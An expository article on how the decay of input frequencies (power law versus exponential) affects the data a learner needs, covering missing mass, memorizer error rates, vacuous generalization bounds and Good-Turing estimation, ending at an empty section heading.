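# Generalization from power-law and exponentially decaying input distributions: how much data rare inputs require

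## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples, and generalization is how well it then does on inputs that were not among them. This depends partly on the program and partly on the inputs, especially on how quickly their frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest. In English, a few words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any page, while most words in a large dictionary rarely appear. When frequencies fall slowly, as in a power law, the rare inputs together make up a large share of what the program meets, so it keeps encountering cases it has never seen. When frequencies fall exponentially, the rare inputs add up to almost nothing. How much more data does a program need under the slower decay to reach the same error? And are the proven guarantees about error on new inputs still informative when rare inputs make up so much of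 the total?

### Learning from a random sample

The setting is supervised learning. A learner receives n training examples, each an input with its correct label (such as an email and whether it is spam), and returns a rule, called a hypothesis, that assigns a label to any input. A loss function measures how wrong each predicted label is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

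A rule's training loss is its average loss over the n training examples. Its expected loss is its average loss over all possible inputs, each weighted by its probability. For the zero-one loss, this is the probability of an error on the next input. Only the training loss is observable. The generalization gap is the expected loss minus the training loss, so a rule with a large gap does much better on its training examples than on new inputs.

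The generalization theorems in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new inputs come from that same distribution. Training a language model on The Wall Street Journal and then applying it to Twitter violates the second assumption, so theorems of this kind don't cover that case.

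If a rule is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training loss and expected loss differ by less than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities. For δ = 0.05, 185 examples put the two losses within 0.1 of each other, and 18,445 put them within 0.01, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. The bound doesn't depend on the probabilities of the individual inputs, so it is the same for English words as for rolls of a die.

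A learner picks its rule after seeing the data, so its training loss can be much lower than its expected loss. In Seldin's example, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n random draws from them, and it may assign "even" and "odd" to ID numbers in any way. It can always fit the sample perfectly, which gives it zero training loss. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the learner can only guess on the others. Its expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, however large n is, as long as the school grows with the sample.

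A memorizer is a learner that recalls the label of every input it has seen and guesses on the rest. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies it as the simplest model of how error falls with data. Its error is proportional to the probability that the next input is new, which statisticians call the missing mass. Memorizers are poor learners, but they isolate the effect of rare inputs on error, because they make mistakes only on inputs they have not seen.

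The target error ε is the largest expected loss one is willing to accept. The sample size for ε is the smallest n for which the expected loss is at most ε. Theorems about the generalization gap instead use ε for the largest acceptable gap. The two definitions agree for a memorizer with noise-free labels, because its training loss is zero.

### Inputs that can repeat

Memory helps a learner only if inputs recur, and whether they can recur depends on the kind of set they form. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) starts from the fact that any computer input is a finite string of bits. We can list all such strings, shorter ones first, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A set that can be numbered this way is called countable. Each possible input in a countable set has its own probability, and a new draw always has a positive chance of matching an earlier one.

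If the inputs are continuous, such as real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a new draw exactly equals any of the n earlier ones is zero. The training loss and the loss on new inputs are then measured at entirely different points, and Suzuki and Wang note that the two losses need not be related without a further assumption. The usual assumption is smoothness, such as Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the loss can change between neighboring inputs.

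Suzuki and Wang call countability a premise rather than an assumption because it always holds on a computer. That is correct but of little use by itself. There are about 10^1888 possible grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and two photographs will practically never match in every pixel. Hutter therefore treats the input spaces of most applications as effectively continuous, and notes that a learner must then generalize to similar inputs, which a memorizer cannot do. One could group similar inputs into cells and count each cell as a single input, which makes the problem countable again. But, as Hutter points out, the cells must not depend on the data or on n, and any sensible partition probably would. Results that rely on repeats are therefore most useful where the same item does recur, as with words, names and perhaps common questions.

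### How fast the frequencies fall

When the inputs form a list, let p_j be the probability of the j-th most frequent input, so that p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ p_3 and so on. A power-law distribution with exponent γ has p_j proportional to j^(-γ), with γ above 1. An exponentially decaying distribution with ratio r has p_j at most a constant times r^j, with r between 0 and 1. The standard example is the geometric distribution p_j = 2^(-j), where r = 1/2.

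The exponent γ must exceed 1 because at γ = 1 the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no constant of proportionality can make the probabilities add up to 1. Yet word frequencies roughly follow γ = 1. Under Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the j-th most common word is roughly 1/j as frequent as the most common one. (*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation past Zipf's work of the 1930s to Estoup, who published it in 1916.) With infinitely many words, the law would have to break down at some rank, as Hutter remarks, so it is best treated as a borderline case. Measured exponents vary with the material. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports about 1 for two collections of prose and 1.5 for computer code, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds 1.23 across 65,026 research concepts.

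What separates the two families is the probability that remains beyond a given rank.

| Distribution | Beyond rank 10 | Beyond rank 100 | Beyond rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, γ = 2 | 0.058 | 0.0060 | 0.00061 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 0.747 | 0.596 | 0.473 |
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(-j) | 0.00098 | 7.9 × 10^(-31) | 9.3 × 10^(-302) |

For a power law, the probability beyond rank J is roughly proportional to J^(1−γ), as replacing the sum with an integral shows. Increasing J tenfold therefore leaves a tenth of the tail when γ = 2, but about four fifths of it when γ = 1.1. In the geometric case, each additional rank halves the tail. To cover 99% of the probability, a learner has to know 7 inputs in the geometric case, 61 when γ = 2, and about 6 × 10^19 when γ = 1.1. A power law with γ well above 1 is much closer to the exponential case than to a power law with γ near 1, so knowing that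 a distribution is a power law is of little use for estimating how many inputs a learner must know unless γ is also known.

A related count is the number of inputs with p_j ≥ 1/n, which are those one can expect to see at least once in n draws. For a million draws, this count is 19 under the geometric distribution, 779 when γ = 2 and about 33,000 when γ = 1.1. It grows like ln n under exponential decay and like n^(1/γ) under a power law. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025), which studies how to estimate all the probabilities from a sample, derives an effective number of classes that grows at the same two rates.

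Exponents from different works need converting before they can be compared. Hutter writes α + 1 for the γ used above. Other authors describe a power law by the fraction of words that occur exactly x times instead of by rank. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) explains how to convert between the two descriptions. If the input of rank j has frequency proportional to j^(-γ), then the number of inputs with frequency above x is proportional to x^(-1/γ), and the density of frequencies is proportional to x^(-(1 + 1/γ)). Zipf's law therefore has exponent 1 by rank and exponent 2 by count.

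### Numerous inputs and enormous values

"Heavy-tailed" is ambiguous in this literature. It may describe many individually rare inputs that together carry much of the probability, or a quantity that is occasionally enormous.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses the many-rare-items meaning for the words a model has to predict. It contrasts this with ordinary imbalance. If two classes occur in the ratio 99 to 1, total failure on the minority class affects only 1% of the data. In text, the infrequent words together can account for most of the data, so a method that makes slow progress on each of them makes slow progress overall. The paper also discusses an older proposal about heavy-tailed noise, meaning very large random errors in the steps by which a network trains. This is the enormous-value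 meaning, which is unrelated to the number of different words.

Losses can also have a heavy tail of this latter kind. Seldin describes a fire alarm for which a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire 3,000,000, and a loss could also have no upper limit. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) bounds the gap when the loss has infinite variance. The bound shrinks as n^(-1/α) for some α above 2, compared with n^(-1/2) when the variance is finite. With α = 3, making the bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times under finite variance.

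Under the zero-one loss, the difficulty with rare inputs comes entirely from how many different inputs there are to learn. A single mistake adds at most 1 to the loss, and an input's rank is only its place in a list.

### When a bound is vacuous

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the gap, or on the expected loss, that holds with high probability over the draw of the sample. A true bound can still be useless in two ways.

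A bound is vacuous in practice if it exceeds the trivial value 1 at the sample size in hand, since no error rate exceeds 1 anyway. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give a case from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Classical bounds of the uniform kind, which hold for every hypothesis in a class at once, need about as many examples as the network has adjustable parameters. A first layer of only 72 units, each connected to all 784 pixels, has 56,448 connection weights, and Dziugaite and Roy report that this is already enough to make such bounds vacuous. Their own method put the error of several networks below 16–22%, while held-out images showed about 3%. These bounds are loose, but they are not vacuous. (The trivial value depends on the loss. For language models, Lotfi, Kuang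 and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, compare a bound with the score of random guessing, about 15 bits per word fragment for a vocabulary of 32,000.)

A bound is vacuous in the limit if it does not tend to zero as the amount of data grows. Suzuki and Wang's bound has a free parameter between 0 and 1, chosen to make the bound small. If this parameter is 1, the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is at least √(1.5 ln n), where n is the number of examples. That is 3.2 at a thousand examples and 4.6 at a million, so the bound gets worse with more data.

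With heavy-tailed inputs, a bound can tend to zero as the number of examples n grows and still be too large to be useful at realistic sample sizes. When the parameter is well chosen, the main term of Suzuki and Wang's bound for a power law is √((ln n)² / ((γ − 1) n^((γ−1)/γ))), up to a constant factor. This tends to zero for every γ above 1, which is why they say their bound is usually not vacuous under a power law. But with γ = 1.1, a plausible value for text, and the constant set to 1, the term is about 23 at a million examples, compared with 0.014 from the corresponding formula for the geometric distribution. It rises from 16 at a thousand examples to a peak near 26 at a few billion, and drops below 1 only at around 10^58 examples, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth.

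## Missing mass: the chance of meeting an input never seen in training

The number of examples a memorizer needs depends on how quickly the missing mass shrinks as the sample grows. Hutter works this out for several input distributions.

### The error of a memorizer

In Hutter's basic model, the n training examples are drawn independently and every input has one fixed label. The learner gives no answer on an input it has not seen, and Hutter counts this as one error.

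Each draw misses input j with probability 1 − p_j, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p_j)^n. The next input is j with probability p_j. The learner therefore fails on input j with probability p_j(1 − p_j)^n, and its total expected error is

E_n = p_1(1 − p_1)^n + p_2(1 − p_2)^n + p_3(1 − p_3)^n + …

This sum is the expected missing mass. With two inputs of probability 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.1^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035 after ten examples, and nearly all of it comes from the rarer input.

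A learner that guesses on new inputs is wrong half the time when there are two equally likely labels, so its error is half the missing mass. Hutter shows that most other loss functions also change the result only by a constant factor. The sample sizes below are for the missing mass, which roughly equals the learner's error when there are so many possible labels that a guess is almost never right.

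### Which inputs cause the errors

After 1,000 examples, an input with probability 1/100 has almost certainly appeared, and it adds only 0.0000004 to the expected error. An input with probability 1/100,000 has probably not appeared, but it is so rare that it adds only 0.00001. An input with probability 1/1,000 adds 0.00037, far more than either, because it is absent from more than a third of such samples and comes up 100 times as often as the rarest input.

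Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, show that p(1 − p)^n rises until p = 1/(n + 1), then falls, and never exceeds 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. They also find the distribution over V possible inputs that maximizes the missing mass. For up to slightly more than V examples, this is the uniform distribution. For more examples, the maximizing distribution gives V − 1 inputs a probability just above 1/(n + 1) each and the remaining probability to one common input.

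An input with probability near 1/n thus adds more to the error than any other single input. But rarer inputs are more numerous, and under a slowly falling power law they add more in total. Inputs with probabilities between 0.1/n and 3/n account for about 86% of the missing mass under exponential decay, 64% under a power law with γ = 2, and 16% with γ = 1.1. With γ = 1.1, 84% comes from inputs that each have less than a one in ten chance of appearing in the sample.

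### How fast the error falls

Let u = n p_j be the expected number of times input j appears among n examples. For large n, (1 − p_j)^n is close to e^(−u), so an input with expected count u adds about (u/n)e^(−u) to the error. How fast the error falls as n grows depends on how many inputs have each expected count.

Under a power law, p_j = C j^(−γ), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected count exceeds u for the first (nC/u)^(1/γ) inputs. Differentiating this gives (1/γ)(nC)^(1/γ) u^(−1/γ − 1) du inputs with expected counts between u and u + du. Multiplying by (u/n)e^(−u) and integrating over u gives

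E_n ≈ c n^(−(γ−1)/γ), with c = (1/γ) C^(1/γ) Γ(1 − 1/γ).

The gamma function value Γ(1 − 1/γ) is the integral of u^(−1/γ) e^(−u) from zero to infinity, which is finite only if γ is above 1. Hutter proves that replacing the sum by an integral changes the result by at most about 1/(en), which is negligible compared with E_n when n is large. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) state an equivalent theorem by Karlin in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*. Karlin's theorem also covers frequencies that follow a power law only up to a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm.

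Under exponential decay with p_j = C r^j, the expected count exceeds u for the first ln(nC/u)/ln(1/r) inputs, so du/(u ln(1/r)) inputs have counts between u and u + du. The factor u cancels, and what is left integrates to

E_n ≈ 1/(n ln(1/r)),

which is 1.44/n for p_j = 2^(−j).

The two rates differ because the distributions have different numbers of inputs at each level of rarity. With ten times as much data, the inputs near the peak are ten times rarer. Under exponential decay their number stays the same, so the error falls tenfold. Under a power law their number grows by a factor of 10^(1/γ), so the error falls by a factor of only 3.2 when γ = 2 and 1.23 when γ = 1.1.

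The error falls exponentially with the number of examples n only when finitely many inputs have positive probability. With ten equally likely inputs, for example, the error is 0.9^n, which drops below 10% after 22 examples and below 1% after 44. Hutter shows that if infinitely many inputs have positive probability, the error is at least of order 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes, even when those probabilities decay exponentially or faster. The error can also fall arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence that decreases to zero, Berend and Kontorovich construct a distribution whose expected missing mass stays above it at every n. Guaranteeing a small error at a given sample size therefore requires an assumption about the distribution.

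### The sample sizes

Reducing the missing mass to ε requires n = (c/ε)^(γ/(γ−1)) examples under a power law and n = 1/(ε ln(1/r)) under exponential decay.

| Distribution | Missing mass after n examples | n for 10% error | n for 1% error | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 1.44/n | 14 | 144 | 2 times |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 0.69 n^(−1/2) | 48 | 4,800 | 4 times |
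| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 0.94 n^(−1/3) | 840 | 830,000 | 8 times |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 1.12 n^(−1/11) | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^22 | about 2,000 times |

At γ = 2, the 61 most common inputs account for 99% of the probability, yet a memorizer needs about 4,800 examples to reach 1% error. The examples are drawn at random, so most of them repeat the few most common inputs.

The ratio r changes the constant but not the rate. With r = 0.99, a memorizer needs about 1,000 examples for 10% error, slightly more than under a power law with γ = 1.5. For 1% error it needs about 10,000, against 830,000 for the power law. A slowly decaying exponential can therefore require as much data as a power law at a loose error target, but it requires far less at a tight one.

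When γ is close to 1, small changes in the assumptions change n greatly. If a memorizer guesses between two equally likely labels on unseen inputs, it reaches 10% error once the missing mass falls to 20%, rather than 10%. This cuts the number of examples required from 48 to 12 at γ = 2, and about 2,000-fold, from 3 × 10^11 to under 200 million, at γ = 1.1.

Hutter gives both the full integral and a shortcut that evaluates it only at its peak, where p_j = 1/n. The shortcut has the right rate but omits the factor Γ(1 − 1/γ), which is 1.8 at γ = 2 and 10.5 at γ = 1.1. For 10% error at γ = 1.1, the shortcut gives n = 2.

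The exponent matters just as much. At γ = 1.23, the value that *Predictable Confabulations* found for research concepts, 10% error takes about 360,000 examples and 1% error about 80 billion. Moving γ from 1.1 to 1.23 therefore lowers the requirement for 10% error nearly a million-fold. If γ is near 1 and measured only to one decimal place, the formula cannot predict n even roughly, though it still predicts how slowly the error will fall.

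The same sum appears in work on human and animal learning. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) defines a learner's level as the probability that it has already mastered the next situation. The error falls exponentially with practice if all situations are equally likely, but as a power law with exponent (γ − 1)/γ, as in Hutter's model, if their frequencies follow a power law.

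Novikov's version also allows for imperfect memory. If a learner masters a situation only with probability w each time it meets it, it needs 1/w times as many examples, and the rate stays the same. If it can also lose a mastered situation, with probability v at each encounter, its error levels off at v/(w + v), which is 10% for w = 0.9 and v = 0.1.

Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the learner's environment. But other mechanisms also produce power-law curves, and Novikov points out that the curves look the same. A power-law curve is therefore weak evidence that inputs missing from training are the cause.

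### Hutter's simulations and the test on a book

Hutter tested the formulas on artificial data, drawing 1,000 data sets of 50 inputs each, both from ten equally likely inputs and from a power law with γ = 2. The average errors followed the exact expected curves. Hutter also fitted power laws to the expected error at γ = 2 and γ = 1.1. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted 1/2 and 1/11, and the approximation was good from about n = 4 for γ = 2 and n = 30 for γ = 1.1. The simulated learner is the one in the formula, so these runs confirm the algebra but are not evidence about other learners.

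Hutter's simulations also show how noisy such curves are. In a single run, the recorded error at each step is 0 or 1, because the learner is either right or wrong on the next input. If the true error is 1%, the average of a hundred runs still has an uncertainty as large as the error itself. Hutter finds that one run is enough if the error is averaged over all its steps. Under a power law, this time-averaged error falls at the same rate as the current error but is γ times as large, because it includes the early mistakes.

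The missing mass also varies from sample to sample. By formulas in Ben-Hamou and colleagues, its standard deviation is about 8% of its mean for γ = 2 and 4,800 examples. For the geometric distribution p_j = 2^(−j), the standard deviation is about 72% of the mean at any large n, because only a few inputs are both rare enough to be missing and common enough to matter, and the missing mass drops sharply whenever one of them appears. This also makes the missing mass hard to estimate from the sample when frequencies fall fast.

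To test real frequencies, Hutter used the first 20,469 words of "book1", a file from a standard collection for testing data compression. The word frequencies were very close to Zipf's law, and more than half of the different words occurred only once. Hutter then calculated the learning curve for an arbitrary word-classification task with these frequencies. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well up to about n = 1,000, after which the error fell faster than the fit.

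The faster fall is partly an artifact of the method. Hutter used the measured frequencies as the true probabilities, which in effect assumes that the language contains only the words in the excerpt, although more text would have brought new ones. Under this assumption the rarest word has a probability of 1/20,469, so the error must fall exponentially once n is well above 20,469.

### Zipf's law with a finite vocabulary

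Under Zipf's law, γ = 1 and the exponent (γ − 1)/γ is zero, so the power-law formula gives no decay rate. The vocabulary must be finite, and Hutter notes that the error eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the probability of the rarest word. The same integral gives the error before that point.

Suppose that the vocabulary has V words and p_j = 1/(H j), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V. For a million words, H is about 14.4, and the rarest word has a probability of about 1 in 14.4 million. For n well below that number and well above H, the integral gives

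E_n ≈ (ln(HV/n) − 0.577)/H.

The error now falls linearly with the logarithm of n. Each tenfold increase in data lowers it by ln(10)/H, or 16 percentage points, whether it starts at 60% or 30%.

| Examples | Missing mass, Zipf's law with a million words |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 0.026 |
| 100 million | 0.000009 |

Once n passes 14.4 million, even the rarest word should have appeared at least once, and the error then falls exponentially. A memorizer needs about 2.2 million examples for 10% error and about 18 million for 1%, an 8-fold increase, compared with 100-fold at γ = 2. Over the earlier range, though, an 8-fold increase lowers the error by only 0.14.

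The size of the vocabulary therefore matters more than the exponent. For any distribution over V inputs, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the expected missing mass is at most e^(−n/V) up to n = V, and at most V/(en) beyond that. So reaching 1% error takes at most about 37V examples, which is 37 million for a million words. This limit also holds for a power law with γ = 1.1 that stops at the millionth word. The 3 × 10^22 in the earlier table is correct only if the list of inputs continues to ranks of at least about 10^19, which is possible for sentences or facts about the world but not for words.

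The list can also be infinite if the frequencies fall slightly faster than 1/j, for example if p_j is proportional to 1/(j (ln j)²) from the second input on. Karlin's results for this borderline case, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate, imply that the missing mass then falls only as 1/ln n. A memorizer therefore has to square its number of examples to halve its error, for instance from a thousand to a million. Almost all distinct inputs in the sample are then singletons, meaning they occur exactly once.

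### Noisy labels

So far every input has had one correct label. Hutter also considers labels that are wrong with some probability q, the same for all inputs. The learner no longer copies a stored label but predicts the average of the labels it has seen for that input, and its loss is the squared difference from the true label probability. The noise itself contributes a loss of q(1 − q) that no learner can remove, and Hutter subtracts it. The remaining loss is approximately

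[1 − q(1 − q)] × (missing mass) + q(1 − q) × (time-averaged missing mass).

The second term is the cost of estimating each input's label probability from a limited number of noisy examples.

Under a power law, the time-averaged missing mass is γ times the current one, so the rate n^(−(γ−1)/γ) is unchanged. With γ = 2 and one label in ten wrong, the noise adds between 9% and 18% to the error. (The range reflects an approximation by Hutter that can understate the estimation cost by up to half.)

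Noisy labels slow learning more when input frequencies fall quickly. With noise, the error scales like the time-averaged missing mass, which equals the expected number of different inputs seen divided by n. Under exponential decay that number grows like ln n, so noise slows the error's decline from 1/n to (ln n)/n. Hutter treats these two rates as equivalent in his summary and omits the logarithm. For a finite list of inputs, noise slows the decline from exponential to order 1/n.

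When the loss is the absolute difference, estimation adds an error term of order n^(−1/2). If γ is below 2, the missing mass falls more slowly than this term and still determines the rate. If γ is above 2, or the decay is exponential, the estimation term determines the rate, and halving the error takes four times the data however light the tail is.

### Why no learner does better on arbitrary labels

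A learner that uses resemblances between inputs can need far less data than a memorizer, depending on the labels. Jiang (2026) proves in *Answer or Abstain* that if each input can have either of two labels, independently of all the others, the lowest worst-case error any learner can reach is exactly half the expected missing mass. This holds for every input distribution, even if the learner knows all the probabilities p_j in advance.

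The proof sets each label by an independent fair coin toss. If input j is not in the sample, the labels in the sample are independent of its label, so any prediction the learner makes for j is wrong with probability 1/2. A sample of n inputs omits j with probability (1 − p_j)^n, and the test input is j with probability p_j, so j adds at least p_j(1 − p_j)^n/2 to the expected error. Summing over all inputs shows that any learner's expected error is at least half the expected missing mass.

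This is the learner's error averaged over all possible labelings of the inputs. Some labeling must be at least as bad as the average, so the learner's worst-case error is at least half the missing mass. (For infinite lists, Jiang tosses coins for only a finite set of inputs and then enlarges the set.) A memorizer that guesses on new inputs has an error of exactly half the missing mass under every labeling, so no learner has a lower worst-case error.

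Seldin's example of the student ID numbers is a special case. With 2n equally likely students and n draws, the expected missing mass is (1 − 1/(2n))^n, or about 0.61 for a large school. No learner can guarantee an expected error below 0.30, half the missing mass. This bound is slightly stronger than the 1/4 that follows from at least half the students never being drawn.

Jiang extends the result to learners that may decline to answer. A correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. Answering is worthwhile only if the learner is at least t sure of being right. For any t of 1/2 or more, the best learner recalls what it has seen and declines everything else. Its score falls short of 1 by exactly the expected missing mass, because it earns nothing on unseen inputs. A learner that guesses on those inputs instead falls short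 by the same amount at t = 0.5, by twice as much at t = 0.75, and by five times as much at t = 0.9.

The lower bound depends on labels that have no pattern. Whether a name belongs to a river is close to arbitrary, but whether a number is even follows a rule, and a learner that finds the rule can label every number correctly after seeing only a few. A learner that shares structure across inputs can therefore succeed with fewer samples than the table lists, although it still needs many samples to learn rare structure. In the model of *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), inputs are built from shared rules, and a learner acquires only the rules whose frequency exceeds a constant divided by n.

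## Estimating the missing mass from the sample itself

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on the probabilities p_j, which are unknown for real data. The Good-Turing estimator estimates the missing mass from the sample alone, by dividing the number of singletons, the inputs that occur exactly once, by n. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

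### Why counting singletons works

If we remove one example from a sample of n, its input is absent from the other n − 1 exactly when it is a singleton. If we do this for each example in turn, the fraction whose inputs are absent from the rest is the number of singletons divided by n. Each removed example is an independent draw from the same distribution, so it can stand in for the next input after n − 1 examples.

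Input j occurs exactly once in n examples with probability n p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1). Summing over all inputs and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1). This equals E_(n−1), the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples, so on average the estimate is slightly too high, but by less than 1/n for every distribution.

Suppose ten draws from the geometric distribution p_j = 2^(−j) give input 1 five times, input 2 three times, and inputs 3 and 5 once each. There are two singletons, so the estimate is 2/10 = 0.2. The missing inputs are 4, 6, 7 and so on, with total probability 1/16 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094. If the draw that gave 5 had given a second 3, there would have been no singletons and the estimate would have been 0, while the true missing mass would have been 1/8.

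Leaving out one example at a time can also estimate the probabilities of other events that depend on the sample. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) applies it to unseen inputs with a property fixed in advance, such as unseen words that are place names. The estimate is the number of singletons with that property, divided by n. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, estimates the probability that the next input is a near-duplicate of one seen exactly k times. For k = 1, the mean squared error is at most about 24/n for every distribution and every definition of near-duplicate chosen before seeing the data. This result is relevant to learners that generalize to similar inputs, but it concerns similarity to inputs already seen, not the missing mass itself.

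### Absolute error is small for every distribution

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimator is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. The 0.608/n figure comes from a uniform distribution over about 1.17n inputs. The estimator's root-mean-square error is thus at most about 0.79/√n for any distribution, or 0.008 at 10,000 examples. No estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n, so a better method could reduce the worst-case root-mean-square error by little more than a third.

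Guarantees for a single sample are weaker. Rajaraman and colleagues quote an earlier bound by McAllester and Schapire that holds with any chosen probability. With 95% probability, the error is at most 0.11 for a million examples and 0.79 for 10,000. For a thousand examples the limit is 2.1, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1.

A small absolute error can also be uninformative. Under the geometric distribution, the missing mass after 10,000 examples is about 0.00014, far below the typical error of 0.008 that the worst-case result allows. Favaro and Naulet (2023) point out in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* that even an estimator that always returns zero is consistent in absolute error, because the missing mass itself tends to zero as the sample grows.

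Relative error (the estimate divided by the true value, minus one) excludes such answers. It is also the error that matters for planning. At γ = 2, for example, estimating the missing mass at half its true value makes the planned sample four times too small.

### No estimator has a small relative error for every distribution

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that for every estimator there is a distribution on which, at infinitely many sample sizes, the estimator's relative error exceeds 1/10,000 with probability at least 1/10,000. They did not try to improve these constants.

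The construction starts from the geometric distribution, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It keeps the first input and splits each later one into two, which get a quarter and three quarters of its probability. Either of the two can get the larger share, so each infinite sequence of choices defines a different "dithered" geometric distribution.

A sample of 6.5 × 2^k examples that contains only the first input, both members of the first k − 1 pairs, and one member of pair k is missing the other member of pair k and every later pair. Pair k has total probability P, and so do all later pairs combined. The missing mass is therefore 1.75P if the unseen member of pair k is the more probable one and 1.25P if it is the less probable one.

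The sample is too small to tell which is the case. The seen member is expected to appear about 0.8 times if its share is a quarter and 2.4 times if its share is three quarters, and many samples are plausible under both. Mossel and Ohannessian pair draws from the two distributions so that they agree as often as possible. With probability at least 2 in 10,000, the two samples are identical and of the kind just described. The estimator must then give the same estimate for both, and no estimate is close to both 1.75P and 1.25P.

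So for each k, at least one of the two choices makes the estimator fail at that sample size, whatever the later choices are. Making the bad choice for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on gives a single distribution on which the estimator fails at all of these sample sizes.

A much simpler argument shows the impossibility for a single sample size. Favaro and Naulet consider two inputs, one of them extremely rare. If the sample contains only the common one, the missing mass could be one in a million or one in a billion, and we cannot tell which from the data. This problem goes away for any fixed pair of probabilities once n is large enough, but with Mossel and Ohannessian's distribution it recurs at arbitrarily large n. Favaro and Naulet also strengthen the impossibility result. For every estimator and every margin below 100%, there are distributions on which the relative error exceeds the margin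 with probability arbitrarily close to 1, at infinitely many sample sizes.

The theorem allows any distribution, but Mossel and Ohannessian show that a consistent estimator exists if the distribution is known to be exactly geometric, with only the ratio r unknown. It estimates r from the average rank of the examples and then computes the probability of the unseen ranks.

### Heavy tails make the missing mass larger and easier to estimate

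The Good-Turing estimate is a count divided by n, so its relative error is small only if the count is large. Rajaraman and colleagues give the mean squared error for large n as the expected value of

(1/n) × [2 D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)],

where S is the number of singletons and D is the number of inputs seen exactly twice. Dividing the square root of this by the expected missing mass gives the typical relative error. The table applies the formula to three of the distributions used earlier.

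| Distribution | Missing mass, n = 10,000 | Singletons | Relative error | Singletons, n = 1 million | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 0.00014 | 1.4 | 118% | 1.4 | 118% |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 0.0069 | 69 | 15% | 690 | 4.7% |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 0.48 | 4,800 | 1.1% | 318,000 | 0.16% |

Under the geometric distribution, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample, because each new rare input soon repeats. About 19% of large samples have no singletons, so their estimated missing mass is zero. *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012) proves that such failures persist at arbitrarily large n for geometric distributions that decay fast enough. Under a power law, the number of singletons grows like n^(1/γ). The missing mass is larger when γ is closer to 1, and the sample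 gives a more accurate estimate of it.

Ohannessian and Dahleh prove that the ratio of the Good-Turing estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1 whenever the frequencies are regularly varying, meaning they follow a power law up to a slowly changing factor. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that this also holds for tails lighter than any power law, as long as the expected number of singletons grows without limit. Frequencies proportional to r^(√j), which fall faster than any power law but more slowly than exponentially, meet this condition.

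Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) show in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that the Good-Turing estimator's relative error on a power law falls as n^(−1/(2γ)), which is roughly one over the square root of the number of singletons. At γ = 2, a hundred times as much data cuts the error about 3-fold. The estimator has this rate without being given γ, and they prove that no estimator has a faster rate on every power law.

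These results hold for each distribution separately, and the sample size needed for an accurate estimate depends on the distribution. Favaro and Naulet prove that no sample size is large enough for all regularly varying distributions with a given γ, because an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities of events can turn any distribution into a regularly varying one. If the change is far smaller than 1/n, a sample of n examples will almost never reveal it. A guarantee at a given n therefore needs a stronger assumption. Favaro and Naulet require the number of inputs with probability above x to stay within a stated distance of the power law for every x, and under that condition the Good-Turing estimator is again close to the best possible.

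### Projecting the error to larger samples

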